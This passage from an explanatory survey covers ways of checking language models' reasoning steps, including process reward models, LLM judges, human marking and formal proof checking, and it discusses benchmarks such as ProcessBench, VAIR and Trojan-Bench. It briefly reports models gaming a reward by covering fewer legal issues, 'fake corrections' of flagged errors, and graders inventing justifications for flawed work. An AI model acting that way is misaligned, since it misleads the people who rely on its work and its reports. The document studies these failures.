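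The way a solution is split into steps can change its score even when every step is correct. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Six steps at 0.98 each give 0.89, but splitting the same solution into twelve steps at 0.98 each lowers the score to 0.78. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this bias. In their tests, though, the top-scoring solution was right about as often with the product (78.2%) as with the minimum (77.6%).

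### Traces that explore and backtrack

These choices matter most for reasoning models, whose traces can run to hundreds of steps and often include abandoned approaches. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) handles such traces by recording which earlier steps each step uses.

One study divided reasoning traces into pieces no longer than a sentence and gave each piece one of eight roles, such as planning, reasoning or reflection. It then linked each piece to the earlier pieces it drew on, using 14 types of link, such as inference, verification and contradiction. Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people on each trace, and agreed closely. Gemini models then annotated 1,260 traces from five other models. For questions from AIME 2024 and GPQA, a Gemini model also judged whether each reasoning step was correct, using the linked earlier steps as context.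 Readers can follow the links forward from a wrong step to see whether any conclusion drew on it and whether that conclusion was right.

In three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B, all from 2025 or earlier), an average of 79.6% of errors never connected to a conclusion. This average gives equal weight to six percentages, one for each model on each benchmark, although the number of errors behind each percentage ranges from 61 to 3,398. One could also use the paper's counts to calculate the percentage across all 8,134 errors.

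| What became of the error | Average of six percentages | All errors together |
|---|---|---|
| Never connected to a conclusion | 79.6% | 82.8% |
| Connected to a right answer | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Connected to a wrong answer | 14.4% | 11.2% |

The main finding holds either way, though about 95% of the pooled errors come from GPQA. Lee and colleagues also report that 32.8% of the errors that reached a conclusion connected to a right answer. The 6.0% in the table refers to the same errors, but as a share of a much larger total that includes errors that never reached a conclusion.

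The finding doesn't hold for all models. In Qwen2.5-32B, which had no reasoning training, only 34% of errors on AIME and 39% on GPQA went unused. A wrong step in a short, direct solution is much more likely to affect the answer.

The step labels are less certain than the links. When the researchers checked 153 flagged errors by hand, they judged 61% to be clear errors, 19% errors to some extent and 20% not errors. They also checked 30 unused errors, and the annotation had missed a link in only 10% of them. Using GPT-5.1 as the annotator for DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces hardly changed the share of unused errors (89.7% instead of 89.3%). But the share connected to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, so the split among the remaining errors is much less reliable.

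### Whether an abandoned error is a fault

Soundness concerns only the steps that the answer depends on, so an error that the model later abandons doesn't make the reasoning unsound. Some false statements are deliberate, as when a model proves a claim by assuming its opposite and deriving a contradiction. Corrections also tend to help. In the ReasoningFlow traces, 64% of the steps that a model explicitly corrected were right beforehand, compared with 84% of their replacements.

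The case for counting abandoned errors is that the step was wrong when the model wrote it, and the model may have avoided the consequences partly by luck. Of the 30 unused errors the researchers checked, a third came before an explicit correction, but 40% went unused because the model switched strategies. A model that drops a mistake without noticing it may rely on the same mistake next time. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), the annotating model must accordingly label a step incorrect if later reasoning corrects a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right.

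Models do not always correct an error, even when a prompt points to it. *FoE* (2026) describes a test that inserted prompts signalling an early mistake. In the alternative solutions a model wrote after its first, refusals to correct and "fake corrections" were more common than true corrections.

An abandoned error may also affect the answer without any visible link, because the model still has the error in its context as it writes the rest. Lee and colleagues compared the links in their graph with a measure of how much each later step changes when the model cannot attend to an earlier one, and the two matched poorly. The graph shows what the written argument depends on, which may differ from what determined the answer. Whether the two agree is the question of faithfulness.

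Someone checking whether the argument for an answer is sound can ignore errors that the model later abandoned. A developer who wants to measure how often a model makes mistakes, or to catch mistakes early, should include those errors. In reasoning models, the error counts with and without abandoned errors can differ by a factor of about five, so an evaluator should report both.

### When omissions matter as much as mistakes

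All these rules label steps the model wrote. In law, an argument whose steps are all correct can still fail because it leaves out an issue that decides the case. There is also usually no agreed sequence of steps to compare the argument with.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIT, a benchmark built from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A model reads the facts and the claim and predicts the court's order. The researchers grade its reasoning using a tree of issues that a language model extracted from the judgment. In one case, the claim at the top is that an insurer must pay after a death. Below it is the question of whether the policy covers the death, which depends on whether it was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Whether it was external depends on whether the person choked or had an existing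 illness.

The score out of 10 is

score = 5F + 2c/N + 3k/N

where F is 1 if the predicted order matches the court's and 0 otherwise, N is the number of issues below the claim, c is the number that the response mentions, and k is the number that it both mentions and decides as the court did.

Suppose a case has five issues and two responses predict the right order. The first mentions two issues and decides both correctly, which earns 5 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 7.0. The second mentions all five and decides three correctly, which earns 5 + 2 + 1.8 = 8.8. A checker that penalized only wrong steps would score the first response higher, because it contains none.

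The rubric's weights are a choice, and the method treats the court's list of issues as complete, so a good argument that the court never discussed earns no points. The researchers also left out cases in which the judge had discretion over the order. People can still apply the rubric consistently. Two groups of lawyers who graded 44 responses reached an agreement of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the lawyers and grader models from the GPT and Gemini families was lower, at 0.62 to 0.74. A comparison showed that Gemini 2.0 Flash graded too generously, often accepting a similar legal concept as the right one.

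GPT-4.1, the best of twelve models available in 2025, scored 5.71. In the insurance case, OpenAI's o3 wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked, while a smaller model, EXAONE 3.5, never listed the three conditions for an accident. Both kinds of failure made models much more likely to get the issue above wrong.

Lee and colleagues then trained a small model by reinforcement learning with this score as the reward. The model decided more issues correctly but mentioned fewer of them, although mentioning an issue never directly lowers the score. They attribute this to the fact that a wrong decision on a minor issue harms the conclusions above it more than omitting the issue does, so the model learned to stick to straightforward issues. Giving a model relevant statutes and precedents, by contrast, improved both coverage and correctness.

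## Methods for checking reasoning steps

Once evaluators have defined what counts as a wrong step, they can have people mark the steps by hand, ask a language model to judge them, or use a model trained to score them. They can also use a program to look for warning signs in the text or to verify each inference by fixed rules. Each method tends to miss a different kind of error.

### Human marking

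A human marker gets written instructions, a problem and a solution split into steps, then labels each step or locates the first error. Many later studies build on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. It covers 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 maths problems.

The researchers mostly chose solutions with a wrong final answer that their current process reward model still rated highly, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful for training as random selection did. Selecting this way also means that PRM800K has relatively few solutions in which unsound reasoning reaches the right answer.

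People who label reasoning steps also make mistakes. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out that labellers qualified for the PRM800K dataset by agreeing with just over 75% of a set of trusted labels, so up to a quarter of the final labels could be wrong. This figure is inferred from the qualifying test and is not a measured error rate.

Zheng and colleagues were stricter when they built ProcessBench. Their markers had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam. The markers still hesitated over olympiad problems when they weren't sure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers dropped the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. Among the flawed solutions they kept from the hardest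 set of problems, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8%.

Human markers are most likely to miss a subtle flaw in a solution they could not have written themselves. Dropping solutions the markers disagree on makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the hardest cases.

### Two tests for automatic checkers

Researchers can test automatic checkers against solutions that people have already labelled. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems that range from school level (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The checker gets the problem and the numbered steps, and must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. A checker that detects an error but points to the wrong step gets no credit for that solution.

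The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the accuracy on flawed solutions and b is the accuracy on flawless ones. A checker with 60% on flawed solutions and 90% on flawless ones scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72, or 72%, slightly below the ordinary average of 75%. The difference grows as the two accuracies move apart. A checker that called every solution flawless would have an ordinary average of 50% but an F1 of zero. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, came fairly close to doing that on OlympiadBench, where its accuracies of 19.5% and 97.3% gave an F1 of 32.5%. The overall ProcessBench score is the average F1 across four sets of problems.

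Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, built a second test by having GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions from PRM800K. It has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. What it adds to ProcessBench is a label for every step, including those after the first error, and a breakdown by type of error. Eight of its nine categories contain planted faults:

- redundant steps and circular reasoning
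- false statements, contradictions between steps, rules applied where they don't hold, and errors stated with great confidence
- missing conditions, and statements altered so slightly that they still look right

The ninth category gives several correct solutions to the same problem and tests whether the checker accepts them all.

PRMBench's score is a weighted sum of two F1 values, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. Each combines precision and recall in the usual way. For wrong steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the checker flags. ProcessBench defines F1 differently, so the two benchmarks' scores are not comparable. PRMBench also counts a true but redundant step as a fault, whereas ProcessBench mainly covers errors that make a solution invalid.

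### LLM judges

An LLM judge gets much the same material as a human marker. Lee and Hockenmaier list three possible tasks for the judge: deciding whether the whole trace is correct, locating the first error, or judging a single step from the question and the steps before it.

One ProcessBench problem asks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution being checked correctly replaces 568° with 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from 2024, worked through the steps, tested the identity at 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified the faulty step. Zheng and colleagues think the best judges did better than the process reward models of the time because the judges had room for this kind of extra work.

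Weaker judges find far fewer errors. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B located the first error in 32% to 52% of flawed solutions, depending on the model and the set of problems. The best guess based only on a step's position would have located the first error in about 19% to 23% of them.

A judge without a reference solution has to work out what is correct, so it is likely to accept errors that it would make itself. A reference helps, but the judge may then reject a valid alternative method, or accept a flawed solution because its answer matches. A judge with a rubric instead can overlook whatever the rubric leaves out.

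Giving a model the answer does not prevent false alarms either. Ling and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-nano, a small 2026 model, the answers to about 200 PRMBench problems from the group on false and contradictory statements. It flagged 78% of the wrong steps but also 33% of the correct ones. Because most steps were correct, its F1 for finding wrong steps was only 0.39. This implies that about a quarter of the steps it flagged were wrong.

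Judges usually write their verdict as text. The nine leading models tested in *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, had to return a list with a plus or minus for each step. If the evaluator has access to the judge's token probabilities, those contain more information. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, score each possible location j of the first error as

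S(j) = log p₁ + … + log pⱼ₋₁ + log(1 − pⱼ)

where pₜ is the probability that the model marks step t as correct, given that it marked all earlier steps as correct. Suppose the probabilities for three steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. The probability that the first error is in step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. For step 1 it is 0.10 and for step 3 about 0.05, which leaves about 0.22 for no error at all. The method therefore picks step 2.

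Gadetsky and colleagues then used these scores, computed over several solutions at once, to train a process reward model without human labels or answer keys. The reward model located the first error in a solution up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the original model did when judging one solution at a time. But it was trained only on the original model's judgements, so it may well miss the same kinds of error.

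### Process reward models

A process reward model reads a problem and a solution and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each step. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict each step's human label at the end of that step, so a single pass over the text scores every step. For ProcessBench, an evaluator can set a threshold such as 0.5 and answer with the first step that scores below it.

Scoring steps with a process reward model takes little compute, but training the model requires labels. Zheng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the human labels in PRM800K, and it scored 56.5 on ProcessBench. Five other open process reward models from 2024 scored between 26.6 and 42.1. The PRM800K model's score fell from 68.2 on GSM8K to 44.3 on the harder Omni-MATH problems. A process reward model is most likely to miss errors that differ from those in its training data.

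Most of these models judge a step only from the text that comes before it. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also uses its own verdicts on earlier steps and the text of later steps, and writes an analysis before each verdict. It put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and 15.7% with them, largely because it no longer mistook useful detours for errors. However, an unfinished solution has to be completed by a model before GPRM can score it. GPRM may also excuse a wrong step because later reasoning repairs it, which is acceptable under some definitions of a correct step but not others.

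Process reward models and judges tend to miss different types of error. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, the best process reward models were worst at spotting knowledge errors, while the best judges were worst at spotting a different type. Using both could therefore catch more errors than using either alone.

### Monte Carlo labels

To avoid paying people, many developers compute the training labels with the method described earlier, in which a model finishes the solution several times (here K times) from a given step. If cₖ is 1 when continuation k reaches the right answer and 0 when it does not, there are two common ways to label the step:

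soft label = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

hard label = 1 if any cₖ is 1, and 0 otherwise

These labels measure whether the model can reach the right answer from a step, which can differ a great deal from whether the step is correct. In the earlier example about tickets, a model wrote that eight £7 tickets cost £54. Suppose it continues from that step eight times, and in six of the continuations it corrects the error and gives the right change. The wrong step then gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. If a model takes a correct first step in an olympiad problem but can't finish the proof in any of eight continuations, both labels for that step are 0.

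A wrong step can also score well even if no later step corrects it, because the solution may still reach the right answer by luck. In ProcessBench, human annotators found errors in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. The solutions came from models from 2024 or earlier, but the error rates suggest that step labels based on final answers are least reliable on hard problems.

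In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, hard labels from seven models agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger models didn't produce better labels. A 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the human labels on 63.1% of steps, while a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model agreed on 65.5%. One likely reason is that a stronger model repairs more errors and so labels more wrong steps as good.

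When an LLM judge discounted continuations that had succeeded by correcting an error in the step, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. A process reward model trained on the original labels scored 30.4 on ProcessBench, and one trained on the filtered labels scored 44.3. The score rose to 57.4 when training also revised labels that strongly conflicted with the model's predictions. Producing the labels takes a fair amount of compute, since eight continuations for each of about a million steps means generating roughly eight million continuations.

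Monte Carlo labels may still be good enough for choosing between finished solutions. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models each pick the best of eight solutions to a problem. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels, picked a correct answer 74.3% of the time, slightly more often than a Qwen model at 73.4%. But on PRMBench, which tests how well models find wrong steps, Math-Shepherd scored 47.0, below the 50 expected from random guessing, while the Qwen model scored 65.5. Across all seven models, the two scores were almost uncorrelated. A correlation would have been hard to detect because the models picked correct answers at such similar rates, but Math-Shepherd's scores at least show that a model can be good at choosing answers and bad at finding wrong steps.

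Detailed labels still seem to matter for finding errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained with large-scale step supervision had the best overall result on ProcessBench, and a model trained on computed pseudo-labels did very badly.

### Text and probability measures

Some methods look for warning signs without trying to decide whether each step is correct. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, use a small classifier to decide whether each sentence contradicts the one before it. For a trace with n sentences, their coherence score is

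coherence = 1 − (number of contradictory adjacent pairs) / (n − 1)

and a trace with only one sentence gets 1 automatically. Consider "126 ÷ 3 = 43. The train therefore covers 43 kilometres in an hour." The two sentences agree with each other, so the trace should get a perfect score despite the wrong division. The measure also misses contradictions between sentences that are far apart. And a model that writes "Wait, 8 × 7 is 56" after writing 54 may lose points for correcting itself.

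In a test of seven models on 975 questions, Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest coherence (0.860) and the lowest accuracy (42.6%). Coherence did not correlate significantly with accuracy across the models and benchmarks. Şenol and colleagues therefore treat a high coherence score as a sign that the classifier found no local contradiction, not as evidence of sound reasoning.

They also ran each question three times and measured how similar the traces were in meaning. GPT-4o-mini had the most similar traces (0.930) but an accuracy of 60.0%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similarity of 0.910 and an accuracy of 78.3%. A model that makes the same mistake in the same way every time would score high on this measure.

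Another approach uses the probabilities that a model assigned to tokens as it wrote the trace. Freja, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *EvalQReason*, average these probabilities over each step to get a distribution pᵢ, then measure how much the distribution changes from one step to the next:

Dᵢ = Σ pᵢ(v) × ln(pᵢ(v) / pᵢ₊₁(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Dᵢ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A classifier then uses these values, along with similar measures, to predict whether the final answer is right. Nobody has to label the steps, but the classifier does need an answer key for training.

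In maths, wrong solutions tended to have larger and less steady changes, and the best classifier for MATH-500 reached an F1 of 0.88. The method found little signal on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the curves for right and wrong solutions were nearly the same. The simpler classifiers that used changes between adjacent steps had only a 58% to 63% chance of ranking a random right MedQA solution above a random wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing.

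Freja and colleagues tested only three models, each with seven billion parameters, because the method needs full token probabilities, which commercial services generally don't provide. More importantly, EvalQReason's classifier learns from the answer key to predict whether the answer is right, so it isn't trained to flag unsound reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

### Symbolic and formal checking

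If a problem can be written in a formal language, a program can check steps by exact rules. Pisano and Navigli do this for planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where each step is a move. A planning program works out the best route to the goal, and fixed rules then give each move one of five scores:

| Score | Type of move |
|---|---|
| 0 | Illegal |
| 0.25 | Legal, but makes the goal unreachable |
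| 0.5 | Means returning to an earlier position |
| 0.75 | Legal, but not on any shortest route |
| 1 | On a shortest route |

They produced almost a million labelled steps this way, as training data for process reward models. The labels are exact for the formal puzzle, but they combine validity with usefulness, since a legal move can score as low as 0.25. A checker would also have to translate a model's prose into moves before applying the rules.

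In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply formal checking to logic problems written in ordinary language. They translate the premises and the claim into Lean. A model then tries to prove the claim and, separately, its negation, and Lean checks each proof. An accepted proof guarantees that the formal claim follows from the formal premises, which no judge or process reward model can guarantee.

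Lean's guarantee covers the proof but not the translation. Suppose the original premises are "Only members may vote" and "Ana is a member", and the translation turns the first into "Every member may vote". Lean will accept a proof that Ana may vote, because that follows from the translated premises, even though it doesn't follow from the original ones. If a bad translation makes the premises contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any claim. The formal version still has to be compared with the original, usually by a person or another language model, with the weaknesses already described.

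A failed proof is also weak evidence against a claim, because the claim may be true even if the model can't prove it. VeriLogic lets the model repair a rejected proof up to three times, then falls back on the model's own prediction. If the premises neither prove nor disprove the claim, the right answer is "unknown", and VeriLogic has no formal check for the reasoning behind that answer. Lean checks only the formal proof, so the accompanying prose explanation can still contain mistakes.

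### Current scores and trade-offs

In a comparison Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, the best ProcessBench score was still 87.9, from o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model used as a judge. Their own GPRM-14B scored 75.8. On PRMBench, GPRM-14B came first with 74.6, ahead of o1-mini with 68.8. People scored 83.8 in the original PRMBench study by Song and colleagues. GPRM's training used planted errors and hard examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with that material.

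The comparison includes no leading models from 2026, and today's best models may well do better. Some 2025 models have been evaluated on Hard2Verify, another test of step checking. According to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, GPT-5 scored 86.5 for judging individual steps but only 70.6 for identifying errors.

No method checks reasoning steps reliably across many subjects while using few resources, so the choice depends on the subject and on which errors would do the most harm.

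| Method | Cost | Coverage | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marking | High: several experts per solution | Any subject the markers know | Misses subtle flaws in work beyond the marker's own ability |
| LLM judge | Moderate: one or more model calls per solution | Almost any subject | Accepts errors the judge would make itself; can raise many false alarms |
| Process reward model, human labels | High to train, low to run | Best on material like its training data | Misses unfamiliar kinds of error |
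| Process reward model, Monte Carlo labels | Heavy computation to train, low to run | Problems with an answer key | Accepts wrong steps that a model can recover from; rejects right steps it can't finish |
| Text and probability measures | Low | Broad for text; probabilities need access to the model and worked poorly in medicine | Rewards consistent or confident mistakes |
| Symbolic or formal checking | Low per check, high to formalise | Problems with a precise formal version | Approves a valid proof of the wrong statement |

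## How often the checkers miss flawed reasoning

A model that can solve a problem can quickly grade someone else's solution by working out the answer and checking whether it matches. This catches flaws that make the answer wrong, but it misses unsound successes, where flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer. Evaluators most need a checker for these solutions, because an answer key already catches wrong answers.

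### Right answers with planted flaws

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this weakness directly. Their dataset, VAIR (short for Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), starts with maths problems and correct worked solutions, mostly from GSM8K and MATH. The researchers then introduced one of four flaws and kept the right answer:

- missing premise (258 solutions): the question loses a fact that the solution still uses
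- shuffled steps (259): the steps appear in random order
- missing step (228): the solution skips a step it needs
- circular reasoning (256): confident academic prose asserts the answer without deriving it

The researchers checked all 1,001 solutions by hand and added two control sets of 861 solutions each, one of the original sound solutions and one of flawed solutions with wrong answers. Graders gave each solution 0 to 3 points, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting a flaw.

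Nine reasoning models took the test, along with 195 adults in the United States who had at least a high-school education.

| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Accept a sound solution | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Reject a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Reject a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

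OpenAI's o1, from 2024, has the lowest figure in the last row. GPT 5 caught 51.6% of the flaws, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. Newer models caught more flaws, but even the best one accepted about one flawed solution in six.

The comparison slightly favors people. They graded only problems based on GSM8K, while the models also graded harder ones. People also rejected 17% of the sound solutions, and a grader who rejects more solutions will catch more flawed ones without being better at recognizing flaws. Averaging the rates of correct grading for sound solutions and for flawed solutions with right answers gives about 79% for people, between 71% and 74% for GPT 5, and at least 87% for Claude Fable 5.

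Process reward models also miss flawed reasoning more often when the final answer is right. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the flawed ones with right answers.

### Answer confirmation bias

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the drop to answer confirmation bias, a tendency to accept a solution's reasoning because its answer is right. They looked for this bias in the models' traces and internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text).

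In the traces, models often solved the problem themselves and confirmed the answer. Many then overlooked the flaw, or noticed something odd and invented a justification. Another language model sorted the traces into these categories, and its labels matched human labels about three-quarters of the time. Only summaries of the traces were available for the closed models. A trace may also not show what determined the verdict, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

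The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. In the open model GPT-oss-20B, a probe distinguished sound solutions from flawed ones with 89% accuracy when the model had graded them correctly. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, the probe's accuracy fell below 50%. But the model's verdict was always correct in the probe's training examples, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict rather than whether the solution was sound. A second probe avoided this problem because its training included the wrongly accepted solutions, but it still did little better than chance on them.

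The third test, called patching, changes the activations directly. The researchers raised the final answer by one, recorded the model's activations at that altered answer, and inserted them while the model read the original solution. In four open models, this changed between 52% and 86% of the mistaken "correct" verdicts to "incorrect".

Patching shows that the answer affects the verdict. It doesn't show that the models would have detected the flaw if the right answer hadn't biased them, because a grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer regardless of its steps. In one of the paper's examples, the patched model's output criticizes the altered coefficient but doesn't mention that the reasoning is empty. The result fits both a biased grader and one that never detected the flaw, which are equally bad for someone relying on the verdict.

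### Whether a missing step is a flaw

Some of the planted flaws are debatable. In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The solution goes straight from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop to the 25 miles between the stops, without showing the subtraction of 15. Many teachers would accept this, and it would pass under ProcessBench's rule on missing justifications because the solution is still correct.

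The grading instructions include an example of a solution with its steps in the wrong order and give it 1 point out of 3, so a model that awards full marks to shuffled steps has not followed them. For missing steps, the instructions mention "logical leaps" but give no example. People with the same instructions performed close to chance on these solutions, which suggests that the standard was unclear or that the gaps were easy to fill without noticing.

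Shuffled and missing steps make up 487 of the 1,001 solutions, so the objection matters. Sun and colleagues give exact detection rates by type for three open models:

| Planted flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

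A solution with a missing premise is hard to defend because it uses a fact that isn't in the question. These models still missed 27% to 37% of such cases. The older o1 missed about 749 flaws in all. Even if those included every shuffled or missing step, it must also have missed at least half of the other flaws.

Claude Fable 5, by contrast, missed about 166 flaws. That is fewer than the number of solutions with a missing step, so its failures could in principle all be cases on which reasonable graders disagree. VAIR is therefore strong evidence of a weakness in older and smaller models, but weaker evidence about the best recent ones.

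### Grading olympiad proofs

Full proofs are harder to check, and graders usually mark them from 0 to 7. Counting how often two graders give the same mark is a crude measure of agreement, since it treats a 6 instead of a 7 as no better than a 0 instead of a 7. Researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa instead:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of proofs that got mark i from one grader and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two graders' marks were paired at random. The 49 cancels, so kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the graders' marks to the average squared difference under random pairing. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

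Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 0, 7 and 7, and a model gives them 0, 1, 7 and 5. The squared differences are 0, 1, 0 and 4, which average 1.25. The average over all 16 pairings of an expert mark with a model mark is 20.5, so kappa is 1 − 1.25/20.5, or about 0.94. A model that gave every proof a 7 would match the expert on half the proofs but have a kappa of 0.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used this measure on Trojan-Bench. They took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planted errors, such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems, each meant to lower the score by a certain number of points. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions and reached a kappa of 0.76. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, none of the 20 models reached 0.70, a threshold some educational testers use for automated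 scoring. Without those aids, the highest kappa was 0.53.

When the models made mistakes, they mostly gave marks that were too high. With the reference and marking scheme, GPT-5 marked about one point too high on average and Kimi-K2.5 almost two. The test covered only 48 solutions to six problems, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the finding that they generally fall short.

### When a marking scheme helps

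The most detailed evidence on marking schemes comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of models available in 2025. Experts marked 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems, and six models then graded the same proofs with different materials. The table gives the average distance from the expert's mark for three of the six grading models.

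| Materials | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 2.11 | 2.84 |
| Plus a reference solution | 1.33 | 1.91 | 2.74 |
| Plus a marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| Plus both | 0.96 | 1.34 | 1.36 |

The scheme helped every model, and much more than the reference solution did. It seems to help mainly by showing the grader how much progress a proof has made. Without either aid, o3 scored the weakest proofs, which deserved 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too high.

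Giving the checkers more material can also make them less accurate. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme increased the error for five of the six models, although the difference for GPT-5 was tiny. On Trojan-Bench, four models agreed less with the experts when given both the solution and the scheme than when given neither. Kappa fell from 0.45 to 0.29 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.28 for Kimi-K2.5, but rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

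Trojan-Bench may add to the problem because its flawed proofs are damaged copies of the reference, so a grader that compares the two texts will find an almost perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were more than a point too high with the aids and about half a point too low without them, which fits this explanation.

A marking scheme can also lead a grader to penalise a valid proof that takes a different route. Ma and colleagues compared an instruction to apply the scheme strictly with one that allowed equivalent approaches. Allowing them reduced the average error from 1.10 to 0.96 when o3 was the grader, but raised it from 1.23 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because a weaker grader awards marks too easily when given this freedom.

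Agreement with the experts also fell when the model graded with a newly generated scheme instead of the one the experts used. Part of the measured agreement therefore comes from using the same scheme, so evaluators who write their own shouldn't expect to match the published figures.

Ma and colleagues' final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs with both aids. Its average error is 0.93 points. It still sometimes gives marks to sophisticated arguments built around a false claim, or deducts marks twice for one flaw. But it is good at choosing between proofs. From sets of 16 proofs by o3, its picks averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for always choosing the best proof and 2.48 for a judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect.

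Repeated judging can reduce leniency too. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write an argument for each mark from 0 to 7, then assess those arguments repeatedly, focusing on the promising ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63 and average overmarking fell from 1.33 points to 0.34. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which few problems outside competitions have.

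### Good averages and poor single marks

Judged by average marks, the automatic grader in IMO-Bench looks far more reliable than the graders on Trojan-Bench. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines, and had it mark proofs by 14 models. The average mark it gave each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. In a separate test, models sorted 1,000 individual proofs into four categories from incorrect to correct, and the best model chose the right category for only 54.0% of them.

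The results differ because models in the second test had no reference or guidelines, and because the first test averaged over 30 problems. If a grader is typically off by about 2 points on each problem and the errors are independent, the average of 30 marks is off by only about 2/√30, or 0.37 points.

A consistent bias in a grader remains after averaging and doesn't show up in the correlation, because adding a point to every model's average leaves the correlation unchanged. The IMO-Bench grader is therefore better suited to ranking models than to deciding whether a particular proof is right. Luong and colleagues found that it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down unusual but correct solutions, and they recommend human checks on individual marks.

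### The same judges on students' work

A judge's error rate also depends on who wrote the solution. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems, and had language models write 224 more answers to the same problems. Human experts marked both sets in the same way. The table shows how often four judges were off by two points or more.

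| Judge | Model-written answers | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

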